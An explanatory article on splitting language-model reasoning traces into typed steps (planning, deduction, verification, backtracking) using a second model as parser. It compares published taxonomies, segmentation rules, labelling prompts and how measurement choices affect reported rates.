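# Breaking long chain-of-thought traces into typed steps with a language model as parser

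## What it means to break a reasoning trace into typed steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and in models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 it can run to hundreds of sentences. Since 2025, a growing number of studies have cut these traces into small steps and labelled each step by its function, such as planning, calculating, checking or abandoning an approach. A second language model usually does the cutting and labelling. Researchers then use the labels to compare models, find where their reasoning goes wrong, or choose training data.

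The traces are hard to read in full, partly because they are long. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1's responses to 100 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark averaged 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o's averaged 690. A token count is easy to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a model that checked its result five times from one that tried five approaches.

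The order of the text is a worse problem than its length. A trace often shows the model trying an approach, rechecking it, dropping it, restating the problem and starting over. Someone who marks only the final answer misses all of this, and someone who reads through looking for mistakes may flag one that the model retracts forty sentences later. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed errors through reasoning-model traces on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It found that 79.6% of the wrong steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The 79.6% may be too high, because language models identified both the errors and the links between steps, and a missed link makes an error look harmless.

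### Terms and a worked example

*Segmentation* means dividing a trace into *steps*, each of which may be a clause, a sentence, a paragraph or a longer block. A *step type* classifies a step by the job it does in the reasoning. A *taxonomy* is a study's list of step types and their definitions. Most researchers fix theirs in advance, though Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model build one from the traces. The *parser* is the language model, together with its prompt and any rules around it, that segments the trace, labels the steps or does both. Some parsers also extract a *payload*, the content that goes with the type, such as the fact derived in a deduction or the claim being tested in a check.

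Suppose a model writes the ten sentences below while solving 18 × 25. Each sentence counts as one step, and the taxonomy has six types: restatement, planning, deduction, verification, backtracking and answer.

| No. | Sentence | Type | Correct? | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to work out 18 × 25. | Restatement | Yes | The problem |
| 2 | I'll split 18 into 10 and 8 and multiply each by 25. | Planning | No claim made | 1 |
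| 3 | 10 × 25 = 250. | Deduction | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 8 × 25 = 180. | Deduction | No | 2 |
| 5 | Adding the two gives 430. | Deduction | Inherits the error | 3, 4 |
| 6 | But 430 ÷ 25 is 17.2, not 18, so I'll drop the split and try another way. | Verification or backtracking | Yes | 1, 5 |
| 7 | I'll take a quarter of 18 and multiply it by 100. | Planning | No claim made | 1 |
| 8 | A quarter of 18 is 4.5. | Deduction | Yes | 7 |
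| 9 | 4.5 × 100 = 450. | Deduction | Yes | 7, 8 |
| 10 | The answer is 450. | Answer | Yes | 9 |

Sentence 6 fits two types. In the first half the model checks 430 against the original numbers, which is verification, and in the second half it abandons the split, which is backtracking. Published schemes treat such sentences differently. The parser prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires exactly one type per step and rules out verification where the model discovers a failure and then changes course, so sentence 6 would most likely be labelled backtracking. Lee and colleagues would cut the sentence in two. Their example is "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", where the first clause is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels at two levels, so a planning sentence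 can sit inside a paragraph labelled verification.

In a trace this short, the choice determines whether verification makes up a tenth of the steps or none of them. People also disagree over such cases. One of Lee and colleagues' annotators labeled a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates as reasoning, while another labeled it as planning.

### Type, correctness and structure

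The last three columns of the table hold different kinds of label that are easy to confuse. The type label describes what a sentence is for. Sentence 4 gets 8 × 25 wrong (the correct answer is 200), but it is still a deduction because it performs a multiplication.

Correctness is judged separately from type. Sentence 5 adds 250 and 180 correctly but still gets a wrong total because it inherits an earlier error, so a grader needs a rule for such steps. Lee and colleagues distinguish these propagated errors from direct ones. A plan such as "I'll split 18 into 10 and 8" can be sensible or not, but it can't be true or false. On the mathematics and science traces, Lee and colleagues have their judge model assess only steps already typed as reasoning, so a mistyped step can be left out of the correctness count.

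Structure records which earlier steps each step draws on. In the example, tracing it back from the answer gives sentences 10, 9, 8, 7 and 1. The wrong multiplication is in sentences 3 to 6, which are not on that path, so it doesn't affect the answer. You couldn't tell this from the type labels or the correctness labels. *ReasoningFlow* labels nodes with types, represents structure as labelled arrows from earlier nodes to later ones, and adds validity as a further annotation. An arrow can represent the reason for taking a step as well as a premise the step uses. A fuller version of the table would link sentence 6 to sentence 7, because the failed check is the reason for the new plan.

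Structure takes the most work to annotate. In Lee and colleagues' data, traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 455.6 nodes, which gives over 100,000 pairs of steps that might be linked. Many studies therefore label only the types of steps, which is reasonable as long as nobody infers more from the types than they show. A high count of verification steps means that the model often wrote something in the form of a check. It doesn't show whether the checks were sound or whether later steps depended on them, which are questions of correctness and structure, respectively.

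### Origins in the study of human problem solving

Psychologists divided spoken reasoning into segments long before language models produced written reasoning. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that what people say while they work counts as data if the researcher can explain how the speech is produced. They held that people told to think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. This claim is about human memory, so applying it to a language model's trace requires separate evidence.

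The types come from research on mathematics education. In *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), Alan Schoenfeld plotted problem-solving sessions on twenty-minute timelines that showed when people were engaged in each of six activities (read, analyze, explore, plan, implement, verify). An episode is a stretch of time spent on one activity. One pair of students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and stayed with it for all twenty minutes. When asked afterwards, they couldn't say how it would have helped. A mathematician working on a difficult problem spent more than half the time making sense of it and kept commenting aloud on the state of the solution. The mathematician solved the problem, although most of the students could recall more of the relevant facts at the start.

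In roughly 60% of the attempts in Schoenfeld's collection of more than a hundred videotapes, students made a quick decision and pursued it to the end. After a course that trained students to monitor their own work, that share fell below 20%, and more of them solved their problems. The sequence of activities held information that a test of knowledge would not have shown, and researchers hope to find similar information in model traces.

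Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the episodes to DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They used Schoenfeld's six activities and a seventh type, Monitor, for remarks such as "But wait, hold on." A model's trace contains much finer steps than a person's thinking aloud, and single sentences were sometimes hard to assign to an episode, so the team added the paragraph labels. Li, Fan and colleagues later added an eighth type, Answer, for the point where the model gives its final answer.

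### Step labels in training

Step labels have also been used to train models, at first to mark whether each step was correct. Three training methods recur in this literature, and each would treat the trace about 18 × 25 differently.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example traces, often ones that a stronger teacher model wrote. Developers commonly keep only examples with a correct final answer. The trace above would pass that filter, so the student model would learn to imitate the wrong multiplication along with the recovery from it.

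An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The model writes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded ones more likely. The trace above earns the full reward, but so would a trace that reached 450 through two errors that cancelled out.

Process supervision trains on judgements of individual steps instead of the final answer alone, so it would single out sentence 4. However, a person or a program has to judge every step.

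For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label each step of a model's solutions as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Splitting the solutions into steps was trivial because the team had first trained the model to put each step on its own line. They then trained a reward model, which scores solutions, on the labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a representative subset of the MATH benchmark's test problems, well ahead of the picks made by a reward model trained on final answers.

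Two of their choices suit short, straight solutions better than today's traces. They supervised each solution only up to its first wrong step. And they scored a whole solution by the probability that every step in it is correct, which they computed as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the reward model's probability that step i is correct. If sentence 4 gets 0.05, the trace about 18 × 25 can't score above 0.05, even if later steps correct the mistake.

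Later work has mostly replaced the human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews one method that estimates a step's quality by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the correct answer, and another that scales this up with tree search. Both methods still label only correctness, so the labels don't show whether a step was a plan, a calculation or a check.

Types entered the training literature with Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They began with a puzzle about two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both started low; Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the outputs:

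- verification, the systematic checking of intermediate results;
- backtracking, the explicit revision of an approach after an error;
- subgoal setting, which breaks the problem into manageable parts;
- backward chaining, which works from the desired result towards the starting numbers.

Qwen's outputs showed all four behaviours more often than Llama's before any reinforcement learning. When the team trained Llama on example solutions that displayed the behaviours before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Training it on examples padded to the same length with placeholder text left it at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length alone didn't explain the gain.

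The team also tried example solutions that showed the behaviours but were all incorrect, and Llama did just as well with those. This is the most direct evidence that the types of steps in a solution can have an effect that doesn't depend on whether the solution as a whole is correct. However, the comparison covers only one game and a 3-billion-parameter model. An incorrect solution may also contain mostly sound steps, so the result doesn't show whether the correctness of individual steps matters.

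### Why language models took over the labelling

PRM800K averages about eleven labels per solution. The training set in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) consisted of traces on about 500,000 mathematics problems, with an average of more than 200 steps per trace. It therefore had over 100 million steps, at least 125 times the size of PRM800K. At five seconds a step, one person would need about seventy working years to label them all.

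Researchers still label small samples by hand, mainly to test a parser or write its instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues hand-labelled 38 of their 1,385 responses. Li, Fan and colleagues hand-labelled 7,067 sentences and used GPT-5 to label the full corpus of 410,991. *ReasoningFlow* has 31 traces labelled by hand and 1,260 labelled by machine.

The type of a step often depends on what came before it. "10 × 25 = 250" is a deduction when the model first works it out and part of a verification when the model repeats it to check a total. A keyword search would take less compute, but a language model used as the parser can follow type definitions written in ordinary prose and use the preceding steps to label the current one.

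Compute still limits the use of language models to label steps in the largest datasets. Li, Xi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label steps for their analysis, but judged that labelling every step in all 500,000 traces would take too much compute. To filter the full training set, they used proxies that took less compute, including the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively".

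## Deciding where steps begin and end, and which types to use

Counting keywords doesn't require splitting a trace into steps. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) counts self-verification with a list of words and phrases such as "check", "confirm", "sanity check" and "make sure". Such a list catches "We need to check whether n is even", which may only state the task, and misses "430 ÷ 25 is 17.2, not 18", which is a check but contains none of the words. A parser can tell the two apart, but its builder must first decide where each step begins and ends and which types the parser can choose from, and both decisions affect every later count.

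### Cutting by rule

The simplest rule is to cut at the end of each sentence. Li, Fan and colleagues do this throughout ThinkARM, the framework they used to label 410,991 sentences. They dropped the paragraph labels used in the earlier study on Schoenfeld's episodes because a single unit makes it easier to add up labels, follow transitions between types and compare models. They describe this as a trade-off in favour of scale and simplicity, and don't claim that sentences are the better unit. Going by the response lengths they report, a sentence averages about 20 tokens.

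Sentence ends are harder to find in mathematical text, where cutting at every full stop would split 17.2 in two. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids this by cutting at a punctuation mark only when whitespace or the end of the trace follows it. It also cuts at line breaks. These rules would still separate "Case 1." from the sentence after it, and cutting at line breaks can split a table.

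*Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) splits traces only at line breaks, which a program can do while the model is still writing. This suits the paper's aim of stopping a model once it has written a set number of steps of a given type. *Probing the “Psyche” of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits traces at blank lines. These units depend on the model's layout, so one paragraph may set up an equation, solve it and check the solution. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore ask annotators to attach every type that applies. The labels then show that a check took place, but not which sentence contains it or how long it was. Layout also varies between models, so a model that gives each equation its own paragraph will appear to take more steps.

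Other researchers split traces at discourse markers such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which signal a turn in the reasoning. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) derived such markers from the first three words of every sentence in 44,662 traces from 12 models. They counted an opening as a marker if it occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three benchmarks, and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common in the corpus. Each of the 5,464 openings that passed starts a new span, and sentences with other openings stay in the span before them. Labelling then needs only a dictionary lookup, so the whole corpus takes under two minutes.

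A marker is a weak guide to what follows it, though. "But x has to be positive" adds a condition, while "But that gives 17.2" reports a failed check. Spans that *ReasonOps* calls Backtracking typically open with "wait" or "wait, no". Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 of these spans in context, all from traces on graduate-level science questions. It classified 85.4% as rechecking a single calculation, fact or claim without changing the method, 12.8% as reopening one part of the problem, and only 1.6% as abandoning the strategy.

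### Cutting with a language model

A language model can place boundaries by meaning, so it can keep a three-sentence calculation together and make the check that follows a separate step. But when asked to list the steps of a messy trace, it may rewrite them as a tidier solution and leave out the repeated checks and false starts that the researcher wanted to count.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote the parser prompt for *SCOPE-RL*, a method for rewarding well-organised solutions, to keep the parser from condensing the trace. It includes instructions to preserve redundancy and hesitation, "DO NOT merge similar steps" and "DO NOT optimize or simplify the reasoning." The parser seems to have condensed the traces anyway. Across five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, average response length ranged from 5,238 to 10,606 tokens, but the average number of steps stayed between 27 and 32. For the three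 largest models, which rarely reached the length limit, that is roughly 175 to 225 tokens a step. At 20 tokens a sentence, each step would cover about ten sentences, which is a lot for what the prompt calls one "actual reasoning action". This may be partly because the output format asks for "what the model is doing in this exact moment", which encourages the parser to describe the text when it should copy it.

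In *Language Matters*, a study of reasoning in eight languages, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o copy each trace and insert separators between steps. They instructed it to change nothing else and to keep tables whole. The output is easy to check because deleting the separators should restore the original text. They then trained a small classifier on about 3,300 traces that GPT-4o had segmented. The classifier predicts whether a new step begins at each line break, and it can't rewrite the text because it only marks positions. Its F1 score on held-out data was about 96%. (F1 combines the share of predicted boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found.) But the "true" boundaries are GPT-4o's, and the team used the same held-out data to choose the training settings.

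*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* combines rules with a language model and gets the same protection:

1. A program cuts the trace into fragments at sentence ends and line breaks.
2. After each fragment, the model generates one token, which either opens a new step or doesn't.
3. The program builds each step from the original fragments, so joining the steps reproduces the trace exactly.

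This also takes much less output. Copying an average DeepSeek-R1 response of 9,250 tokens means generating at least that many again, whereas one decision per sentence would need around 460. In its training runs, the method stops after ten steps and leaves the rest of the trace as a single block. That is enough to pick out an early step, but anyone studying whole traces would have to remove the limit.

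### Sentences that do two jobs

Even when a trace is split correctly into sentences, one sentence can serve two functions. In sentence 6 of the 18 × 25 example, the model reports a failed check and then drops its approach. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues cut such sentences in two, which keeps both functions, but no punctuation mark reliably shows where to cut, so someone has to judge. For the 31 traces they labelled by hand, one author set all the boundaries and every annotator worked from them, so the agreement they report covers only the labels.

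The other option is to keep the sentence whole and rank the types. The scoring prompt in *SCOPE-RL* sets a strict order of priority, and the parser gives each step the highest-ranking label that fits. Ranking labels mixed steps consistently, but it undercounts the low-ranking types, especially in longer steps, which are more likely to contain something that ranks higher.

### Counting steps or counting tokens

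Even after a trace is split into labelled steps, "how much verification" has two common meanings. The invented traces below are the same length in both sentences and tokens.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Verification sentences | 10, each 60 tokens long | 20, each 6 tokens long |
| Other sentences | 40, each 15 tokens long | 30, each 36 tokens long |
| Total | 50 sentences, 1,200 tokens | 50 sentences, 1,200 tokens |
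| Verification as a share of sentences | 20% | 40% |
| Verification as a share of tokens | 50% | 10% |

Trace B contains twice as much verification as trace A when measured in sentences, but only a fifth as much when measured in tokens. The sentence count is closer to how often the model checks its work, while the token count is closer to how much of its output the checks take up. The verification sentences in trace B may mostly be remarks such as "Let me check that", followed by calculations that the parser labels as deductions.

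Segmentation can also change a type's share of the steps without changing its share of the tokens. If a parser merged the ten verification sentences in trace A into one paragraph and the other forty into nine, verification would fall from 20% of the steps to 10% but still make up 50% of the tokens. The token share changes only when a merged step mixes types or the parser rewrites the text.

Published studies use both measures. Li, Fan and colleagues report shares of tokens. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, use shares of sentences to compare models and shares of tokens to measure the effect of their intervention. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, report that models often find the correct solution early and then spend excessive tokens on verification.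 That excess could easily go unnoticed in a count of steps. Both measures are useful in *Apriel-Reasoner*, where the trained model takes about as many steps as its base model but writes fewer tokens in each. Shares of steps don't reflect that shortening, but they do show that steps adding nothing new fell from 21.4% to 14.2% of all steps.

### Where the types come from

Some taxonomies start from a theory of human reasoning. ThinkARM takes seven of its eight types from Schoenfeld. Chen, Wu and colleagues combine ideas from logic, education and cognitive psychology into 17 types in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. These types are defined independently of the traces and allow comparison with research on people. But a theory of human problem solving can leave out things that models do. Li, Fan and colleagues added the eighth type, Answer, because training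 teaches models to present a final answer in a prescribed format. Chen, Wu and colleagues say that traces don't directly simulate cognition, and they use the human categories only to describe the text.

Other taxonomies start from the traces. Venhoff and colleagues read 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and listed six behaviours: initialization, deduction, knowledge augmentation, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. They wanted behaviours they could strengthen or weaken by changing the model's internal activations. They say the list may be incomplete. It has no general type for verification, and the closest is example testing, where the model tries a case to test a hypothesis.

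Belkhiter and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify types of step in 100 traces on mathematics problems, then merged the overlapping suggestions into a taxonomy of 13 types called ReasonType. Types suggested this way can capture habits that a theorist wouldn't think to list, but they can also differ in kind. Formula Substitution describes an operation, Verification a purpose and Self-Talk a manner of writing, and one sentence could fit all three. Belkhiter and colleagues later trained small classifiers on GPT-4o-mini's labels and took their good scores as support for the taxonomy. The scores show that the types correspond to differences in wording that a small model can learn. But because the types and labels came from the same model, the scores don't show that anyone else would distinguish the types in the same way.

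*ReasonOps* finds types without labelled examples. Lee, Queen and Zou converted each of their 5,464 sentence openings into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering algorithm to group openings with similar vectors. This produced seven types: Initiating, Qualifying, Grounding, Inferring, Hypothesizing, Backtracking and Constraining. The procedure still involves some judgement. The team tried six to eleven clusters and kept the number whose groupings best matched a language model's labels, and a language model named the clusters.

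Three judge models then read held-out spans and assigned each to one of the seven types, using the types' names, descriptions and typical openings. They agreed with the clustering, which is based on each span's opening words, for 70% to 76% of the spans, compared with 14% for guessing. *ReasonOps* is best understood as a taxonomy of how models phrase their reasoning steps, so it is more useful for comparing styles across models than for counting how often they check their work.

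Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, define types by what a step does to the solution so far. Their parser assigns each step an operation and a payload, and a program applies it to a tree of the results that the model has established:

- DERIVE adds a result.
- ASSUME opens a branch for a hypothesis.
- VERIFY records a verdict on a result.
- PRUNE closes a branch.
- CONFIRM commits to an answer.
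- RESTATE repeats a result.
- META changes nothing and has no payload.

The payloads use a fixed vocabulary, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. The program can then check whether a model has derived something new or repeated itself in other words. This requires a formal description of every task, with its facts, allowed actions and goal. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote these descriptions for logic-grid puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems, but an essay question has no such description.

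*SCOPE-RL* labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error. These labels mix a step's function with its correctness and its value. A reversion is a needless retreat from correct reasoning, so "Wait, let me reconsider" is a reversion after a sound step but may be useful after a faulty one. The parser therefore has to judge the earlier reasoning before it can label the step. The labels work well for a reward because each translates directly into a bonus or a penalty, but they are ambiguous as a description of behaviour. The share of reversions could fall because the model reconsiders less, or because it makes more mistakes that are worth reconsidering.

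The table compares these taxonomies with several others. Li, Xi and colleagues use four types to compare traces from two teacher models. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues include *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in their comparison of annotation schemes.

| Taxonomy | Types | Unit | Origin of the types | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xi and colleagues | 4: propose, deduce, verify, backtrack | Step, over 200 in an average trace | Follows earlier work on reasoning behaviours | Comparing training data |
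| Tam and colleagues | 4, plus Others | Block of one or more lines | The four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues | Comparing reasoning across languages |
| *SCOPE-RL* | 5 | One "reasoning action", often about 200 tokens | Designed for a reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 6 | Sentence | Reading of traces | Steering a model's behaviour |
| *ARBOR* | 7 operations with payloads | Roughly a sentence | Effects on a tree of results | Locating failures |
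| *ReasonOps* | 7 | Span that starts at a common opening | Clustering | Identifying models, predicting correctness |
| ThinkARM | 8 | Sentence | Schoenfeld's theory, plus Answer | Comparing models |
| *Thought Anchors* | 8 | Sentence | Preset list | Measuring how steps influence one another |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | 8 | Step | The same four behaviours, plus four types to cover the rest | Comparing a model before and after training |
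| *ReasoningFlow* | 8 for steps, 14 for links | Sentence or clause | Manual annotation of traces | Mapping the structure of traces |
| ReasonType | 13 | Text between line breaks | A language model's suggestions, merged | Stopping generation early |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | 17 in 5 groups | Paragraph, with several types allowed | Logic, education, psychology | Comparing correct and incorrect traces |

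### How much detail a parser can handle

More types let researchers ask more specific questions, but each new type adds boundaries that the parser can get wrong. Tam and colleagues began with a richer taxonomy that included categories for reading the problem and for abduction (inferring the most plausible explanation). They dropped it because its complexity "exceeded the classification capabilities of current LLMs", and instead used four behaviours and a category for everything else.

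They give no scores for the richer version, and their labelling model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this isn't a fixed limit. GPT-5 later matched the human label on 86% of ThinkARM's hand-labelled sentences, with eight types to choose from. A better model helps when the text contains the answer and a weaker model overlooks it, but some distinctions are hard because the text doesn't settle them.

*ARBOR* documents several ambiguous cases. A sentence such as "So Bob is in house 5" may derive a fact, restate one or report that it holds, and these are different operations. A bare "Yes." may be a verdict on a check or just narration. Li, Wang and colleagues found that even their carefully adjudicated reference labels for such cases were inconsistent from trace to trace. When scoring the parser, they therefore treat certain pairs of labels as equivalent if the payloads agree. This is reasonable for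 their purpose, because the tree ends up with the same fact in the same place. But the score accepts some confusions between VERIFY and DERIVE, so it would not suit someone who wanted to count verification steps.

Rare types are also hard to evaluate. In ReasonType, Heuristics makes up less than 1.5% of the labels. A detector that never predicted it would be right on more than 98.5% of steps, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a parser can find it. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "present" and "absent" with equal weight, gives that detector about 0.5. Belkhiter and colleagues' detector for Heuristics scored 0.69 on average. They had replaced one 13-way classifier with a separate detector for each type because the imbalance made a single classifier hard to train. A thousand hand-labelled steps would contain at most about 15 examples of Heuristics, too few to estimate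 a parser's accuracy on it reliably.

A common remedy is to label in detail and merge types afterwards, since labels that are too coarse can't be split without relabelling. Merging only helps if the types the parser confuses end up in the same group. Chen, Wu and colleagues define Problem Structuring as breaking a problem into parts, often by outlining a plan, and Strategic Planning as proposing a plan or roadmap. "First I'll find the roots, then test each one" fits both definitions. Problem Structuring belongs to the analysis group and Strategic Planning to the suggestion group, so merging the 17 types into five groups would not remove this confusion.

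A taxonomy also needs a type for ordinary steps. If it lists only four notable behaviours, a parser that must choose one will label routine algebra as one of them. Tam and colleagues prevent this with an "Others" category, and *Apriel-Reasoner* does so with a default type, forward reasoning.

### Why rates from different papers don't compare

The sentence "Let me verify the total" would count as verification in *Apriel-Reasoner* and most likely as Verify in ThinkARM. In *ReasonOps* it is Initiating, because "let me verify" belongs to the same cluster as "let me think". In *ReasoningFlow* it is Planning, and a "verify" link connects it to the step being checked. Venhoff and colleagues' taxonomy has no obvious place for it. A researcher measuring the share of verification steps would therefore count this sentence under the first two schemes but not the other three, even if all five teams labelled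 the same trace without mistakes.

Two schemes can both have a verification type and still measure different things. Li, Fan and colleagues classify 10.2% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens as Verify, while in *Apriel-Reasoner*, 8.1% of the trained model's steps are verification. These figures don't show that DeepSeek-R1 checks its work more, because the units and the definitions differ. ThinkARM has a separate Monitor type for remarks such as "But wait, hold on", while the *Apriel-Reasoner* prompt excludes checks that end in a change of course. The models were also working on different problems.

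Counts may not be comparable even when the definitions are identical. Tam and colleagues counted the same four behaviours in two ways, using one model's answers to the MATH-500 problems in eight languages. In the earlier method, from Gandhi and colleagues, a language model reads the whole trace and reports how often each behaviour occurs. Tam and colleagues' own method divides the trace into steps first, then labels each step. The table shows the average number per trace for three of the languages.

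| Reasoning language | Backtracking, whole-trace count | Backtracking, step by step | Verification, whole-trace count | Verification, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.66 | 0.76 | 6.90 | 7.27 |
| Chinese | 5.89 | 0.65 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Japanese | 1.87 | 0.60 | 8.53 | 3.58 |

Tam and colleagues say that their procedure always gives lower numbers, but it gives higher ones for verification in English and Chinese, so a reader can't correct for the difference with a constant factor. The ranking also changes, since Japanese has the most verification of all eight languages by the first method but comes fifth by the second. The comparison includes no human counts, so it doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

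### Choosing a unit and a taxonomy

The size of each step should depend on how the labels will be used. Deleting steps from training data or rewarding particular steps requires knowing exactly which text each label covers, so the model should only mark boundaries. Whole sentences are usually enough for comparing how models divide their effort. Splitting sentences is worth the extra work when studying smaller moves, such as whether a model expresses doubt and then checks its work. Paragraphs are risky unless each step can have several labels. Whatever the unit, a program should join the steps back together and compare the result with the original trace before anyone labels them.

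It is easier to choose types by starting from the comparisons planned for the results. If no comparison depends on the difference between planning and exploring, the taxonomy doesn't need both. A type also has to be recognisable from the text that the parser will see, and common enough to appear a few dozen times in a hand-labelled sample. Two people labelling the same handful of traces will soon find the definitions that overlap, and rewriting a definition takes much less work then than after labelling 400,000 sentences. The definitions should include a default type for routine steps and a rule for sentences that fit two types. It is better to record correctness in a separate label, even if the labels will be used to compute a reward, because type and correctness can always be combined later.

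Reusing an existing taxonomy saves work and makes results easier to relate to earlier ones, but only if the study also reuses the unit, the definitions and the labelling procedure. The safest way to compare a new model with published figures is to run the old and new traces through the same parser. If the old traces aren't available, a study can at least report each type's share of both steps and tokens and publish its full prompt, so that others can see what it counts as "verification".

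## Getting a language model to label the steps

Once the trace is split into steps and the taxonomy is settled, the parser needs instructions for assigning types. A one-line definition of each type is enough to label a step like "10 × 25 = 250", but not a step that nearly fits two types. Most choices in a labelling run, from the wording of the definitions to the number of repeated samples, are meant to make the parser label such steps consistently.

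### Definitions with exclusions

*Apriel-Reasoner* includes the full prompts that its team gave to GPT-5.4. One call cuts the trace into steps, and another takes the list of steps and returns one type for each. Most of the type definitions include a sentence beginning "Not this if" that directs the model to another type for steps that almost fit.

Verification and backtracking need exclusions because a model often drops an approach right after a check fails. The prompt separates them as follows:

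- In verification, the model tests a result it has already computed against a known condition. The test may succeed or fail.
- If the model finds a failure and then changes course, the change of course is backtracking.
- Backtracking has two parts. The model acknowledges that a step was wrong or an approach failed, and then it redirects. Merely going on to the next calculation doesn't count.

The table applies these rules to variations on the 18 × 25 example.

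| Step | Type under the rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ÷ 25 is 17.2, not 18. | Verification | The check fails, but the model hasn't changed course. |
| 430 ÷ 25 is 17.2, not 18, so I'll try another way. | Backtracking | The step contains both the failure and the redirection. |
| Next, 8 × 25 = 200. | Forward reasoning | The model moves on without reversing anything. |
| 450 ÷ 25 is 18, so 450 is right. | Verification or "other" | Two rules conflict. |

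The segmentation prompt leaves the size of the steps to GPT-5.4, so the model may also split the second sentence in two, which would add a verification step.

The conflict in the last row comes from an instruction near the end of the prompt. After assigning the types, GPT-5.4 must check whether each step's conclusion already appears in an earlier step. If it does, the type becomes "other", which the paper reports as non-productive, even when the step looks like verification. A successful check normally confirms a conclusion already in the trace, so following the instruction literally would relabel many successful checks as "other". Failed checks would keep their type because they produce something new. Relabeling successful checks conflicts with the definition of "other", which covers only restatements that add no new computation or verification.

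The ambiguous rule matters for the paper's findings because it concerns the line between verification and non-productive steps. Verification rose from 5.3% of steps in the base model to 8.1% after training, while non-productive steps fell. A rule that overrides the other definitions needs its own test on a few dozen steps before the full run.

### A labelling run in detail

The *Apriel-Reasoner* prompt contains no labelled examples, but Li, Wang and colleagues give many to their parser for *ARBOR*, Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights. They describe the rest of their procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

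Each payload has to fit the formal description of the task, which the paper calls a schema. In a block-stacking problem, where a clear block is one with nothing on top of it, "So red is clear now" might become DERIVE with the payload clear(red). A labelling run has five stages:

1. A program compares the words of each step with the schema and notes which blocks, facts and actions the step names.
2. The program retrieves similar steps, with their labels, from other traces on the same task.
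3. The parser receives fifteen steps to label, together with the fifteen before them and the labels it gave those.
4. It returns an operation and a payload for each step as JSON, a structured text format. Software constrains the output to that format.
5. The parser labels the whole trace five times independently, and a majority vote decides each step's label.

Constrained output prevents invented types and broken formatting, so a program can read every response. It doesn't make the labels correct. It may not stop the model from skipping a step either, so the program should also check that the step numbers in the response match those in the request.

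The program that builds the tree records what the model has established so far, so the parser is never given a summary of it. This helps with questions that can't be answered from a window of thirty steps, such as whether a result first appeared a hundred steps earlier. *Apriel-Reasoner* instead uses GPT-5.4 to compare each step with all the earlier ones, which requires the full list of steps in a single call.

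Showing the parser its own earlier labels helps it stay consistent, but it can also spread mistakes. If the parser labels one restatement as a derivation, it may label the next one the same way. This also means the parser must finish one group before it starts the next, so a team can process many traces in parallel, but not the groups within one trace.

### What improved the labels

Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each change against adjudicated reference labels. The table gives their results on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems that includes block stacking. Except where noted, effects are in percentage points of accuracy, and mislabelings that don't change the tree don't count as errors.

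| Change | Effect | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved labelled examples | +3.3 | Yes |
| Audit of the reference labels, with new rulings | +1.0 | Yes |
| The parser's own labels for the preceding steps | +0.6 | Yes |
| Facts from the schema beside each step | +0.4 | Yes |
| Four rounds of tidying the prompt | 0.0 to +0.3 per round | Where neutral or positive |
| More examples per group | +0.16 | No |
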